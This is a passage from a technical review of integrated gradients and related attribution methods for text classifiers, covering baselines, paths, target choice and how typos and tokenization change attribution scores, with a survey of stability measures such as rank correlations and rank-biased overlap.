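With padding as the baseline, discretized integrated gradients beat integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. Human raters also preferred its highlights, though this is evidence only that the highlights seem plausible to people. The reason for the improvement is less clear, because most of the gain for DistilBERT on IMDb reviews did not require a path through similar words. Log-odds there (lower is better) was −0.446 for integrated gradients, −0.878 for Sanyal and Ren's best version, and −0.834 when they picked anchors at random from the whole vocabulary.

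Enguehard objects to the straight path for a different reason. The path changes all the words at once, so the blended sentence may mean something quite different from the original. Sequential Integrated Gradients scores one word at a time. The baseline for each word is the original sentence with only that word masked, and the path moves only that word, from the mask token's embedding to its own. The method then divides all the scores by the norm of the score vector. With mask baselines, it had higher comprehensiveness than integrated gradients in seven of the nine combinations.

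Completeness now holds separately for each word. Before the final division, a word's score equals the output for the full sentence minus the output with that word masked. Masking each word in turn and rerunning the classifier would therefore give the same ranking, apart from numerical error, without any gradients. In "a touching film" with a zero baseline, the method gives 0.014, 0.285 and 0.031, the same values as the deletion column in the previous section's table. Like deletion, it is weak on redundant words, such as those in "beautiful and lovely". It also has an advantage on comprehensiveness, because that test also removes words and measures the drop in output.

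The method takes longer on longer texts. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with about 25 words each, it takes about 25 times as long as integrated gradients with the same number of steps. Enguehard found that fewer steps were enough. With 10 steps per word, the method needed the same amount of computation as integrated gradients with 250 steps, and its comprehensiveness on BERT was still higher, at 0.373 against 0.352.

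Sinha Roy and Kundu return to moving all the words together. They worry that Sanyal and Ren's path can stray far from both ends, so they first place evenly spaced points on the straight line. They then look for real words near each point, choose one as an anchor and adjust its numbers as Sanyal and Ren do. They report better results than both earlier methods on nearly every measure, but they also changed the baseline from padding to mask. Their figures for integrated gradients on SST-2 match Sanyal and Ren's padding results to the third decimal place. The table compares the comprehensiveness results for SST-2.

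| Method | Baseline | DistilBERT | BERT | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Padding | 0.251 | 0.235 | Enguehard |
| Integrated gradients | Mask | 0.445 | 0.345 | Enguehard |
| Discretized | Padding | 0.310 | 0.292 | Enguehard |
| Discretized | Mask | 0.384 | 0.287 | Enguehard |
| Sequential | Padding | 0.466 | 0.393 | Enguehard |
| Sequential | Mask | 0.473 | 0.392 | Enguehard |
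| Uniform Discretized | Mask | 0.389 | 0.293 | Sinha Roy and Kundu |

Once the baseline is the mask token, the plain straight line does better than either path through real words. Enguehard found the same for the discretized path in all nine combinations and concluded that the gaps between words matter less than Sanyal and Ren had thought. The comparison with Sinha Roy and Kundu is looser, since their figures come from separate experiments. Still, it looks as though much of what they credit to the path came from the baseline. (Other researchers smooth or reweight the path to make the scores steadier, which a later section covers.)

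### The number of steps

On a straight path, more steps bring the scores closer to their exact values, but after a point the ranking of the words hardly changes. For integrated gradients on DistilBERT, Sanyal and Ren measured a completeness gap of 8.1 percent with 10 steps, 3.4 percent with 30, 1.2 percent with 100 and 0.7 percent with 300. Log-odds did not improve as the gap shrank, moving only from −0.984 to −0.940.

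Ten steps may be enough for someone who only wants to highlight the most important fifth of the words. Comparing scores before and after a typo takes more steps. If the scores miss the correct total by 8 percent, a small difference between the two texts' scores could be numerical error from using too few steps.

When the path runs through real words, changing the number of steps changes the path itself. Each extra step in Sanyal and Ren's algorithm adds another word, and the completeness gap grew from 2.3 percent with 10 steps to 11.0 percent with 300. To reduce the gap, they inserted midpoints between existing points without changing the route, which lowered it from 4.9 to 1.9 percent on a 30-step path. Sinha Roy and Kundu report much larger median gaps, 30 to 110 percent for Sanyal and Ren's method and 15 to 31 percent for their own, even with midpoints. Both ranges are far above the 5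 percent that Sundararajan and colleagues treat as acceptable.

### Probability or raw score

The user can apply integrated gradients to a class's probability or to its logit. Sundararajan and colleagues define the method for an output between 0 and 1, while *Jacobian Scopes* applies it to a logit.

The scores depend on whether the user explains a single logit, the gap between the two logits, or the probability. A single logit can be misleading because a word that adds 2 to the logits of both classes gets a score of 2 for "positive" even though the probabilities stay the same. If the user explains the gap instead, that word gets a score of 0. Scores for the gap can also differ from scores for the probability. The probability responds most to the gap where the classifier is undecided, so those points on the path count for much more in the probability's scores than points where the classifier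 is confident.

In "a touching film", choosing the gap or the probability as the target makes no difference to the words' shares, because each word's effect on the gap is the same all along the path. The choice does matter for a toy classifier whose gap is 6u + 6v², where u and v stand for two words and both go from 0 to 1. If the target is the gap, each word scores 6. If the target is the probability, u scores about 0.38 and v about 0.12, because most of v's effect on the gap comes late on the path, when the probability is already close to 1 and can't rise much further.

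Users see the probability, so it is the natural target for explaining a decision to them. The logit gap seems better for debugging a very confident classifier, since it keeps rising after the probability has levelled off. With two classes, the scores for "negative" are the scores for "positive" with their signs reversed, whichever target is used.

### Signed sum or vector length

Each token still has 768 scores. Taking the length of this vector of scores, as *Jacobian Scopes* does, loses the sign and the completeness that a plain sum keeps. It can also reverse the ranking of tokens. A token with 768 scores of 0.001 has a sum of 0.768 and a length of 0.028. By length, it ranks far below the previous section's token with scores of 0.5 and −0.5, whose sum is 0.

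The length of a token's vector of scores depends on the choice of axes, which weakens the case for using it to measure how large the positive and negative parts are before they cancel. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, each of which moves by 1 from baseline to input, and the average gradients are 1 and −1. The two scores are 1 and −1, so their length is 1.41 and their sum is 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, and adjusting the network to match, puts all the movement along one axis and all the gradient along the other. Both scores are then 0, so the length falls to 0 while the sum is still 0.

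Enguehard, and also Sinha Roy and Kundu, keep the signed sum but divide the scores by their L2 norm, so a strong prediction and a weak one can look the same. If every contribution in "a touching film" were ten times smaller, the probability would be 0.565 instead of 0.931, but the scaled scores would still be 0.10, 0.98 and 0.20.

### Two results from 2026

The question of familiar inputs has become more pressing with newer language models, and two papers from 2026 approach it from opposite sides. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* introduces Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. During training, a random share of the tokens in each text, from none to all, is replaced with mask tokens, and the model has to restore the originals. Guide Labs argues that the model therefore learns to treat the mask token as "no information at this position", which makes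 it a familiar input rather than an arbitrary one.

The argument is stronger for Steerling-8B than for BERT. A baseline that masks every position is within the range of Steerling's training but probably outside that of BERT's, which masks only part of each sentence. For both models, the argument applies only to the baseline and not to the intermediate points on the path, because each position in training held either a word or a mask, never a blend of their vectors.

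*Jacobian Scopes* studies autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, and concludes that averaging gradients along a path makes attributions worse. In one example, the plain gradient traced the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia", while integrated gradients gave disproportionate weight to the first few tokens. Near the zero baseline, the gradients were large and fell steeply after those first tokens. The paper attributes this to attention sinks, meaning that these models tend to direct much of their attention to the earliest tokens, whatever those tokens are. Further along the path, the largest gradients often belonged to words like "and".

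The paper also tested six models on two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating from German. For each of 1,000 passages per task, the test replaced the top-scoring 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. Gradient times input is the most useful comparison, because here it differs from integrated gradients only in using the gradient at the actual text instead of the average along the path. Integrated gradients did clearly worse than gradient times input in six of the twelve combinations of model and task, about equally well in five, and better in one, translation with Google's Gemma-3 4B.

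When the researchers replaced words with padding tokens instead of zeros, the differences for the Gemma models disappeared. Integrated gradients still did worse than gradient times input in all four combinations with Meta's Llama models, and the two methods were level with Alibaba's Qwen models in both versions of the test. So the harm from the path looks real for Llama, but the results don't support a general rule about language models.

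All of these experiments used a zero baseline, 20 steps, a logit as the output and vector length as the token score, so they can't separate the effect of averaging along a path from that of starting at zero. Enguehard's results on padding and mask tokens give some reason to suspect that starting at zero affects the scores. Many autoregressive models have no mask token to use instead. For these, Enguehard suggests padding, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest padding or the zero vector, but the original objections to both still apply.

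### What a published attribution has to state

Reproducing a set of scores requires knowing all of these settings. The last column gives one possible choice for each.

| Setting | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact trained version and its tokenizer | A named, downloadable version of BERT |
| Target | The class, and whether the scores explain its probability, its logit or a gap between logits | Probability of "positive" |
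| Baseline | The vector or token, and what happens to the markers and position numbers | Mask token at every position, with markers and position numbers unchanged |
| Path | Straight, or the algorithm with its neighbourhood size and anchor rule | Straight |
| Steps | Their number and placement, and the remaining completeness gap | 100 evenly spaced steps, gap below 1 percent |
| Token score | Signed sum or vector length, and any scaling afterwards | Signed sum, no scaling |
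| Words | How the scores of word pieces combine | Sum of the pieces |

The list should also include the model's output at the baseline. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the scores for a prediction of 0.93 account for a rise from 0.50 or from 0.71.

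## Why can a one-letter edit change the scores of other words?

If two people use these same settings to score the same review, but one of them mistypes a word, the scores of the other words will usually differ too. Integrated gradients calculates every word's score from gradients along a path that ends at the whole text, so changing one word changes the path for all of them. A typo also tends to turn one token into several, which moves later words to new positions and lengthens the baseline.

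### From one letter to several tokens

BERT's tokenizer starts splitting a word by taking the longest opening stretch that is in its vocabulary, and a wrong letter makes that stretch shorter. For example, it splits "rathee", a mistyped "rather", into "rat" and "hee". The table shows real output from the tokenizer. The last example comes from *Adv-BERT* and the others from Kumar and colleagues.

| Word | Its tokens | With a typo | Its tokens |
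|---|---|---|---|
| and | and | abd | abd |
| its | its | 8ts | 8, ts |
| rather | rather | rathee | rat, hee |
| driving | driving | drivibg | dr, ib, g |
| robustness | robust, ness | robustnesss | robust, ness, s |

"Abd" is in the vocabulary, so it stays whole. An extra letter at the end of a word has little effect on the pieces before it, which *Adv-BERT* gives as the reason insertions lowered BERT's accuracy least. Hitting the wrong key, as in "9wn" for "own", lowered accuracy most. Newer tokenizers also split misspelt words. For example, "young" is one token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg" (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*).

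Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured the disruption for five families of tokenizers. They counted how many tokens someone would have to add, remove or replace to get from the clean sequence to the noisy one. One wrong character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. (They also report that character noise disturbs the tokens 4 to 10 times as much as word deletion. That figure compares corrupting a given share of the characters with deleting the same share of the words, and a text has several times as many characters as words.)

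Each new token has its own embedding, and nothing in the lookup step makes the embeddings of "rat" and "hee" add up to anything like the embedding of "rather". Kumar and colleagues argue that the embeddings of "nat", "ue" and "e" cannot approximate the embedding of "nature", because "nat" has an unrelated meaning. They argue from examples and do not measure the distances, but it is hard to see how a lookup table could put the two close together. Tokens can't change by small amounts, so an edit that a reader barely notices can greatly change the numbers that the network receives.

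The jump may shrink in later layers. Tao and colleagues compared character edits with word edits that changed the same number of tokens, and the character edits moved a model's representation of the sentence only about a third as far. So a misspelt word that is split into pieces probably keeps some of its meaning. Discarding the pieces doesn't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues tried a tokenizer that keeps words whole and replaces any misspelt word with an "unknown" token. With 10 percent of the characters wrong, BERT's score on a sentence-similarity test fell from 0.69 to 0.41, compared with 0.89 to 0.65 with its usual tokenizer.

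### Models that read characters or bytes

Some models avoid broken words by reading characters, or the bytes that encode them. An English letter takes one byte, so "touching" and "touchnig" are both eight bytes long and differ in only two, and later words keep their positions. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) describe the result in *TokSuite* as a predictably altered sequence of familiar bytes, whereas a tokenizer built on words and word pieces would produce unfamiliar fragments.

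Models that read characters or bytes tend to cope better with typos. In *ByT5* (2021), every kind of noise tested did less damage to a byte-level model than to mT5, a comparable model that reads word pieces. Tao and colleagues gave the same extra training to CANINE, which reads characters, and to BERT and two of its relatives. With 10 percent of the characters replaced at random, CANINE kept 70 percent of its score on a sentence-similarity test, while the other three kept 49 to 55 percent. When words were deleted instead, all four did about equally well. We would expect this pattern if the tokenizer causes much of the trouble with typos.

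Altıntaş and colleagues ran a more closely controlled comparison, training 14 language models that differed only in their tokenizers. The advantage of reading bytes almost disappeared for English. On English questions with typos and similar noise, accuracy fell by 15 percent on average and by 14 percent for the model that read bytes. The smallest drop was 10 percent, for a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They suspect that this model did well because its tokenizer limits how many ways the same word can be split. Reading bytes may therefore matter less than getting similar tokens for similar text.

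These experiments all measured outputs, not attributions. In a byte-level model, a swap or replacement doesn't change the number of tokens, which removes one reason for the scores to shift, but the gradients can still change.

### "A touchnig film"

In the earlier example "a touching film", contributions of 0.2, 2.0 and 0.4 gave a total of 2.6 and a probability of 0.931 for "positive". Suppose someone types "touchnig", and the tokenizer splits it into three pieces that contribute 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The total falls to 1.2 and the probability to 0.769, so the label is still "positive". With the all-zero baseline, the scores are:

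| Word | Score before | Share before | Score after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.033 | 8% | 0.045 | 17% |
| touching / touchnig | 0.331 | 77% | 0.134 | 50% |
| film | 0.066 | 15% | 0.090 | 33% |
| Total | 0.431 | 100% | 0.269 | 100% |

The score of "film" rose by a third and its share more than doubled, although the edit didn't change that word. Completeness explains part of this, because it requires the scores to add up to the output's rise above 0.5. That rise is now smaller by 0.162, but the score of "touchnig" fell by 0.197, so the other two words must gain a total of 0.035.

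The score of "film" rises because its average gradient rises, while its distance from the baseline stays at 0.4. In the original text, "touching" helps bring the total to 2.6 at the end of the path, where the sigmoid has nearly levelled off and the gradient is only 0.064. With the typo, the total reaches only 1.2, where the gradient is still 0.178. The average gradient over the path therefore rises from 0.166 to 0.224, and the score of "film" becomes 0.4 × 0.224, or 0.090.

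Explaining the logit gap instead of the probability would remove this effect. The gap in this classifier is the total, so "film" would score 0.4 before and after the edit. Its share of the total would still rise from 15 to 33 percent because the total shrinks. Its rescaled score would also rise, from 0.20 to 0.53, under Enguehard's method from the previous section, which divides the scores by the length of the score vector.

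The score for "touchnig" also depends on how the scores of its three pieces are combined. The table uses their sum, which preserves the total. Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, tried averaging the scores and taking the one with the largest absolute value, keeping its sign. They chose the largest because pieces with opposite signs dilute the average. The pieces of "touchnig" score 0.112, 0.022 and 0. The word therefore gets 0.112 under their rule, which keeps it ahead of "film", but only 0.045 under the average, which puts it level with "a" and at half the score of "film". Someone comparing the texts before and after the typo could therefore report a change in the top word that was caused by the averaging.

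Unlike the toy classifier, BERT takes word order into account. The edit moved "film" from the third token to the fifth, so BERT adds different position numbers to its embedding. In the film line from the first section, Kumar and colleagues introduced four typos, which raised the token count from 13 to 17 and moved "beautiful" from tenth to twelfth. Only words after a typo move, so a typo in the last word of a sentence shifts only the closing marker.

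The baseline also gets longer when the text does. In the toy classifier, this makes no difference with a baseline of zeros, but it does with the filler token from the previous section, which contributes 0.3 in any position. Three fillers add up to 0.9 and five to 1.5, so the probability at the baseline rises from 0.711 to 0.818, which is above the 0.769 for the mistyped text. The scores now add up to −0.049, and "touchnig" scores −0.049, where "touching" scored 0.220. The classifier still labels the text "positive", but a reader of these scores might well conclude that it had treated part of the text as negative. A mask baseline could cause the same problem in short texts, where Sinha Roy and Kundu found that a real classifier's output depended heavily on the number of masks.

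### When words reinforce each other

In "a touchnig film", the scores of "a" and "film" both rise by 35 percent, so their order stays the same, but words that interact can change rank. Suppose a classifier's raw score is u + v + uv, where u comes from one word, v comes from another, and the product represents how they strengthen each other, as "genuinely" and "touching" might. With a zero baseline, each word gets half of the product, so the words' scores are u + uv/2 and v + uv/2.

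For u = 1 and v = 0.5, the scores are 1.25 and 0.75. A typo in the first word lowers u to 0.3, and the scores become 0.375 and 0.575. The word that nobody edited has lost 0.175 and moved into first place. (It would have taken first place even without the product, because u has dropped below v. The product is what lowers its score.)

The product can also reverse the order of two unedited words. If a third word contributes 0.6 and doesn't interact with the others, the three words score 1.25, 0.75 and 0.6 before the typo, and 0.375, 0.575 and 0.6 after it. The typo reverses the whole ranking, so the third word now scores higher than the second even though neither was edited.

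A typo can change the scores of other words even when the predicted probability stays the same. Suppose the edited word has an embedding of two numbers, u₁ and u₂, the unedited word has an embedding of one number, v = 0.5, and the raw score is v + u₁v + u₂. If an edit changes u₁ from 1 to 0 and u₂ from 0 to 0.5, the raw score is 1 both times, so the probability doesn't change. The unedited word's score still falls from 0.75 to 0.5, because it had received half of the u₁v term, which is now zero.

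Real networks may create an interaction when they compensate for the typo. Tsuji and colleagues tested language models on naming a word from its definition, using only definitions that the models had answered correctly when spelled properly. One stray letter or digit in the most important part of the definition lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 to 86 percent for the 2-billion-parameter version and 95 percent for the 27-billion-parameter version. So the models usually recovered the intended word.

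Tsuji and colleagues also looked for neurons, single values inside the network, that were more active on misspelt text. Switching off the 0.5 percent that responded most strongly to typos lowered the smaller model's accuracy on misspelt definitions to 73 percent, but it also lowered accuracy on clean ones to 84 percent, so these neurons clearly have other functions too. The researchers think some of them use the wider context to repair the misspelt word, based on where these neurons are in the network.

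If BERT does something similar, "film" may help it to recognise "touchnig". The gradient for "film" would then include an influence on the output that the word did not have in the clean text. This is only a plausible guess, because Tsuji and colleagues did not calculate attributions.

### A limit on how far an unedited word can move

For edits that leave the number of tokens unchanged, such as "and" to "abd", there is a simple limit on the change in any other token's score. Let x be the original text as one long list of embedding numbers, x′ the baseline, and x + η the edited text. The edit η is zero everywhere except in the edited token's embedding. For an unedited token with embedding e and baseline embedding b, write g for the part of the gradient that belongs to it. Its score is

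A = (e − b) · ∫₀¹ g(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. After the edit, e and b are the same as before, but each point on the path has moved by αη. The new score Ã therefore differs from A by

Ã − A = (e − b) · ∫₀¹ [g(x′ + α(x − x′) + αη) − g(x′ + α(x − x′))] dα

Now suppose that the network's gradient has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that when the input moves by some distance, the gradient changes by at most L times that distance. The points have moved by α‖η‖, where ‖η‖ is the length of η, so the bracket is at most Lα‖η‖ long. The average of α between 0 and 1 is ½, and a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. This gives

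|Ã − A| ≤ ½ × ‖e − b‖ × ‖η‖ × L

The factor of ½ appears because the two paths start at the same baseline and separate gradually. In the example u + v + uv, the unedited word is 0.5 from its baseline, the edit has size 0.7 and L is 1. The limit is ½ × 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.175, exactly the amount by which the score fell. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) uses the same quantities, including the ½, to bound how much small changes to an image affect a variant of the method.

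A token whose embedding equals the baseline's has ‖e − b‖ = 0, so its score stays at zero however the other tokens change. The size of the edit is measured in embedding space, where replacing one letter can change all 768 numbers. L measures curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes from point to point. A linear classifier has no curvature, so an edit to one word can't affect another word's score. This is why "film" kept its 0.4 when the target was the logit gap. The only part of the curvature that matters here is how fast the unedited token's gradient changes as the edited token changes. If two words don't interact, that rate is zero, even if the output curves sharply in response to each word separately.

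The limit is more useful for explaining the shifts than for predicting them. Myana and colleagues note that Lipschitz constants are generally impossible to calculate for deep networks, and a constant large enough for the worst point on the path will be too large for most of the others. The limit also does not apply to "touchnig", because the old and new texts have different numbers of tokens, so there is no η to measure.

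As a control to match "you" and "neg", Tsuji and colleagues forced the correctly spelled "young" into two tokens, "y" and "oung". Scoring a text with this split would show how much of a shift comes from the splitting alone, since the spelling has not changed.

### Curvature in image classifiers

The idea that curvature makes attributions fragile comes from work on images. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for changes to photographs that were too small for a person to notice and kept the predicted label, but changed the attributions as much as possible. Their explanation uses the Hessian H, a table of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the gradient for input i changes as input j changes. For a small edit δ, the gradient changes by about H × δ, so editing one pixel can change the score of another.

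They compare the output to height on a map, where the gradient points straight uphill, at right angles to the contour lines. A deep network's landscape consists roughly of many flat slopes that meet at edges. Near an edge, a short step can lead from a slope that faces east to one that faces north. The step barely changes the height, but it changes which way is uphill, so the attribution goes to different inputs.

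More inputs make this worse. Ghorbani and colleagues consider a network that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, w · x, and passes it through one curved function, such as the sigmoid. Suppose an edit changes every input by the same tiny amount, raising those with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. Every change then increases the sum. With equal weights and a weight vector of length 1, the sum changes by 10 times that amount for 100 inputs and by 100 times for 10,000.

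In this network, however, every input's gradient changes by the same factor, just as the scores of "a" and "film" both rose by 35 percent. Ghorbani and colleagues normalise their attributions so that only relative values count, and after normalisation the plain gradient in this network does not change. For the inputs' relative scores to change, the network would have to compute something closer to the product uv.

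Deeper networks have such interactions, and they also allow the attribution to change while the prediction stays the same. On 1,000 small images, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that changed the attribution most was nearly perpendicular to the direction that changed the class score most. Integrated gradients was the hardest to attack of the three attribution methods they compared. Averaging gradients over a path probably helps, since a sharp change in the gradient at one point then affects only part of the score.

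Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further by choosing what the new attribution should look like. They altered a photograph of a dog until its attribution resembled that of a cat picture, while the network's output stayed nearly the same. This worked for all six attribution methods they tried, including integrated gradients.

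All the images that produce the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it at every point. Moving along the surface can therefore turn the gradient only as fast as the surface bends. On a circle of radius r, walking a distance d turns the perpendicular by an angle of d/r, so the same short walk turns it much further on a small circle than on a large one. For two points p and q on the surface, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

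‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, q)

Here n is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ is the strongest curvature nearby, and d(p, q) is the length of the shortest route along the surface from p to q. On a winding surface, this route can be much longer than the straight line between the points, so two nearly identical images can have very different gradients.

With ReLU, the surface is made of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the curvature is infinite and such a limit is useless. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore prove their result for softplus, a rounded version of ReLU with the formula (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βz)). A larger β makes the bend sharper. The slope of softplus changes at a rate of up to β/4, and the limit on the gradient's change grows in proportion to β. A later section covers methods that use this to make attributions more stable. BERT uses GELU, another smooth relative of ReLU, so it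 has no such kinks, but smooth functions can still bend sharply.

The theorem applies to the plain gradient and to edits that leave the output exactly the same. For integrated gradients, Dombrowski and colleagues rely on their experiments. The limit derived above covers integrated gradients directly and allows the output to change, but it requires a bound on the curvature that holds everywhere between the old path and the new one. This requirement is demanding for a typo, because replacing an embedding can move the input far outside the region where the Hessian at a single point is a good approximation. The change to a photograph is small enough for that approximation to hold fairly well.

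However, a typo cannot shift the input in an arbitrary direction, because the result must consist of the embeddings of existing tokens. Ghorbani and colleagues suggested that restricting images to a limited set of values might protect their attributions for a similar reason. Text already has that restriction, but the steps between its permitted values are large.

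## How is the stability of attributions measured?

Researchers measure stability by scoring a text's tokens before and after an edit, then calculating one number for how closely the two lists of scores agree. One common measure ranges from −1 (complete reversal) to 1 (perfect agreement). For "a touching film" and "a touchnig film", it can give either 0.91 or −0.41 with the same classifier and attribution method, depending on how the researchers combine the scores of the three pieces of "touchnig" into one score for the word.

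### Matching the words

When a typo splits a word into several tokens, the original and edited texts have score lists of different lengths, so the pieces must be merged before the lists can be compared. In the earlier example, the pieces of "touchnig" score 0.112, 0.022 and 0, "film" scores 0.090 and "a" scores 0.045. The table compares the merged scores with the original ones. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, and Spearman correlation uses only their ranks.

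| Rule for the pieces | Score of "touchnig" | Top word | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.134 | touchnig | 0.91 | 1 |
| Largest piece | 0.112 | touchnig | 0.82 | 1 |
| Average | 0.045 | film | −0.41 | 0 |

Summing the scores of a word's tokens seems the best default for integrated gradients, because only the sum preserves completeness. Marjanović and colleagues used the average when they ranked words by gradient to choose which to edit. They tried several rules on a sample and kept the one that ranked very common words such as "the" lowest. That test is sensible for clean text, but it doesn't show how a rule behaves when a typo splits a word.

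The words also need matching by position, because matching by spelling would treat "touchnig" as a new word and "touching" as a missing one. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, encountered this problem with LIME, an attribution method that deletes random words from a text and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses. LIME gives each distinct word one score, so a replaced word disappears from the list of scores. If its replacement already occurs elsewhere in the text, the list also gets shorter. Matching by position solves both problems for typos within a word, but a paraphrase may have no word-for-word match.

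### Correlations, ranks and top words

Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of scores follow a straight line. It stays the same if every score in one list doubles or rises by the same amount, so it can't show whether the scores have become weaker overall. One very large score can also dominate it.

Spearman correlation replaces the scores with ranks. For n words without ties, it is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the change in each word's rank. Kendall correlation is the number of word pairs that kept their order minus the number that changed order, divided by the total number of pairs. Neither measure depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so a swap between words scored 0.011 and 0.010 counts as much as one between words scored 0.6 and 0.1 if both swaps involve the same ranks.

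Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Can We Really Trust Explanations?*, also report the share of words whose rank changed and the overlap of the top k words. In their example, the scores of four words change from 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. Three of the four ranks change, and two of the top three words stay in the top three. Top-k overlap doesn't depend on the order within the top group or on anything below it.

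These measures can give opposite results. Suppose five words score 0.60, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. One edit keeps the first word's score the same and reverses the order of the other four scores. Another edit instead swaps the scores of the first two words, so a word that hardly mattered now has nearly all of the total score.

| Measure | Minor words reverse | Top two words swap |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.996 | −0.18 |
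| Spearman correlation | 0 | 0.9 |
| Kendall correlation | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Overlap of the top three | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Overlap of the top one | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Share of ranks changed | 80% | 40% |
| L2 distance (length of the difference between the lists) | 0.04 | 0.81 |

Most readers of a highlighted sentence would care far more about the swap at the top, yet both rank correlations are higher for it, indicating greater stability. The problem is worse in long reviews because they contain many words with scores near zero. The share of ranks changed is especially sensitive. If the last of ten words moves to the top, all ten ranks change, though the other nine words keep their order. Spearman correlation would be 0.45 and Kendall correlation 0.6. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests of integrated gradients on long reviews, 85 percent of ranks changed but Spearman correlation was 0.91.

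Burger and colleagues prefer rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list. It takes the overlap between the top d words of the two lists at each depth d, and averages these overlaps with weights (1 − p)p^(d−1). A smaller p concentrates the weight on the first few words. The team chose values of p that put 90 or 95 percent of the weight on the top two to five words, depending on the dataset. In the five-word example, p = 0.5 gives 0.78 when the minor words reverse and 0.50 when the top two swap. With p = 0.9, the scores are 0.88 and 0.90, so which edit looks worse depends on p.

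The Jaccard index divides the number of words that two lists share by the number that appear in either. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024) calls it coarse. If an edit replaces m of n words, the index is (n − m)/(n + m), which falls to 0.5 only when the edit replaces a third of the words. Few edits that preserve the meaning replace that many. The index is more useful for comparing the top few words than for comparing whole lists.

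The choice of similarity measure can determine an experiment's result. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) counted an attack on LIME as successful if similarity fell below a threshold. With Kendall correlation, almost every attack succeeded at every threshold, which the paper attributes to LIME's random variation. Scores from rank-biased overlap and a weighted Jaccard index were much harder to lower, because both measures effectively require the top few words to change.

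### The centre of mass

Sinha and colleagues condense each list of scores into an average position. If aₜ is the score at position t, counting from 0, the centre of mass is

Σ t × aₜ / Σ aₜ

and the measure is how far this centre moves. It does not register changes that balance out. If scores of 0.3, 0 and 0.3 become 0, 0.6 and 0, all the credit has moved to the middle word, but the centre is at position 1 both times.

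Negative scores cause a worse problem, because the denominator can come close to zero. For scores of 0.3, −0.4 and 0.2, the centre is at position 0. If the last score falls to 0.15, the centre jumps to −2, two places before the sentence starts. Burger and colleagues used this measure to guide a search for damaging edits and found that the centre often moved far while the ranking changed little. With this measure, it is better to count positions in words than in tokens.

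### Dividing by the size of the edit

None of these measures accounts for how much the text changed. A Lipschitz-type measure divides the change in the attribution by the change in the input and takes the largest ratio among nearby inputs. For images, the denominator can be a distance between pixel values. Text has no such distance when a typo changes the number of tokens, so it needs a different denominator.

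Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, use

k(s) = max [(1 − r)/2] / dₛ(s̃, s)

where s is the original text, s̃ is an edited text with the same predicted class, and r is the Pearson correlation between their attributions. The denominator dₛ represents how noticeable the edit is. In one version, it is the distance between two sentence embeddings, which are vectors meant to capture the meaning of a whole text. In another, it is the relative rise in perplexity, a number that is high when a language model gives the text low probability. They also count new grammatical errors but report them separately. A high k means that a barely noticeable edit changed the attribution a lot. The average of k over a dataset is their overall measure.

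One example uses the sentence "press the delete key". Changing "press" to "hit" gives a correlation of −0.05 and a k of 30, while changing it to "newspaper" gives a correlation of 0.6 and a k of 1.1. The numerator is 2.6 times as large for "hit", but k is 27 times as large, so most of the difference comes from the denominator. This makes sense, because changing "press" to "newspaper" is not a small edit. But k therefore depends heavily on a second neural network's estimate of similarity, particularly when it rates the two texts as almost identical.

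For typos, the denominator is probably too large. The networks behind sentence embeddings and perplexity usually split misspelt words into pieces too, so they may treat "touchnig" as a bigger change than a human reader would. The ratio would then make the attribution look too stable. The perplexity version also has a negative denominator when an edit makes the text more fluent. Ivankay and colleagues reject counting changed characters because words with similar spellings can have very different meanings. That objection is weaker for typos that don't produce another real word, so a character count may be a fairer denominator for them.

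*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) describes earlier measures that divide the change in the attribution by the change in the model's internal representations or in its logits. A large change in the attribution is less surprising if a typo has greatly changed the logits, and dividing by the change in logits allows for that.

### Which edits count

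Random edits show the average effect of an ordinary typo, while worst-case edits show how bad the result could be. Marjanović and colleagues average the Pearson correlation over texts with 5 percent of their words edited. Ivankay and colleagues search for the worst case, so their result depends on how many edits they try. If one random edit in 20 pushed the correlation below some threshold, a search through 50 independent edits would find at least one such edit 92 percent of the time, so a worst-case figure means little without the size of the search.

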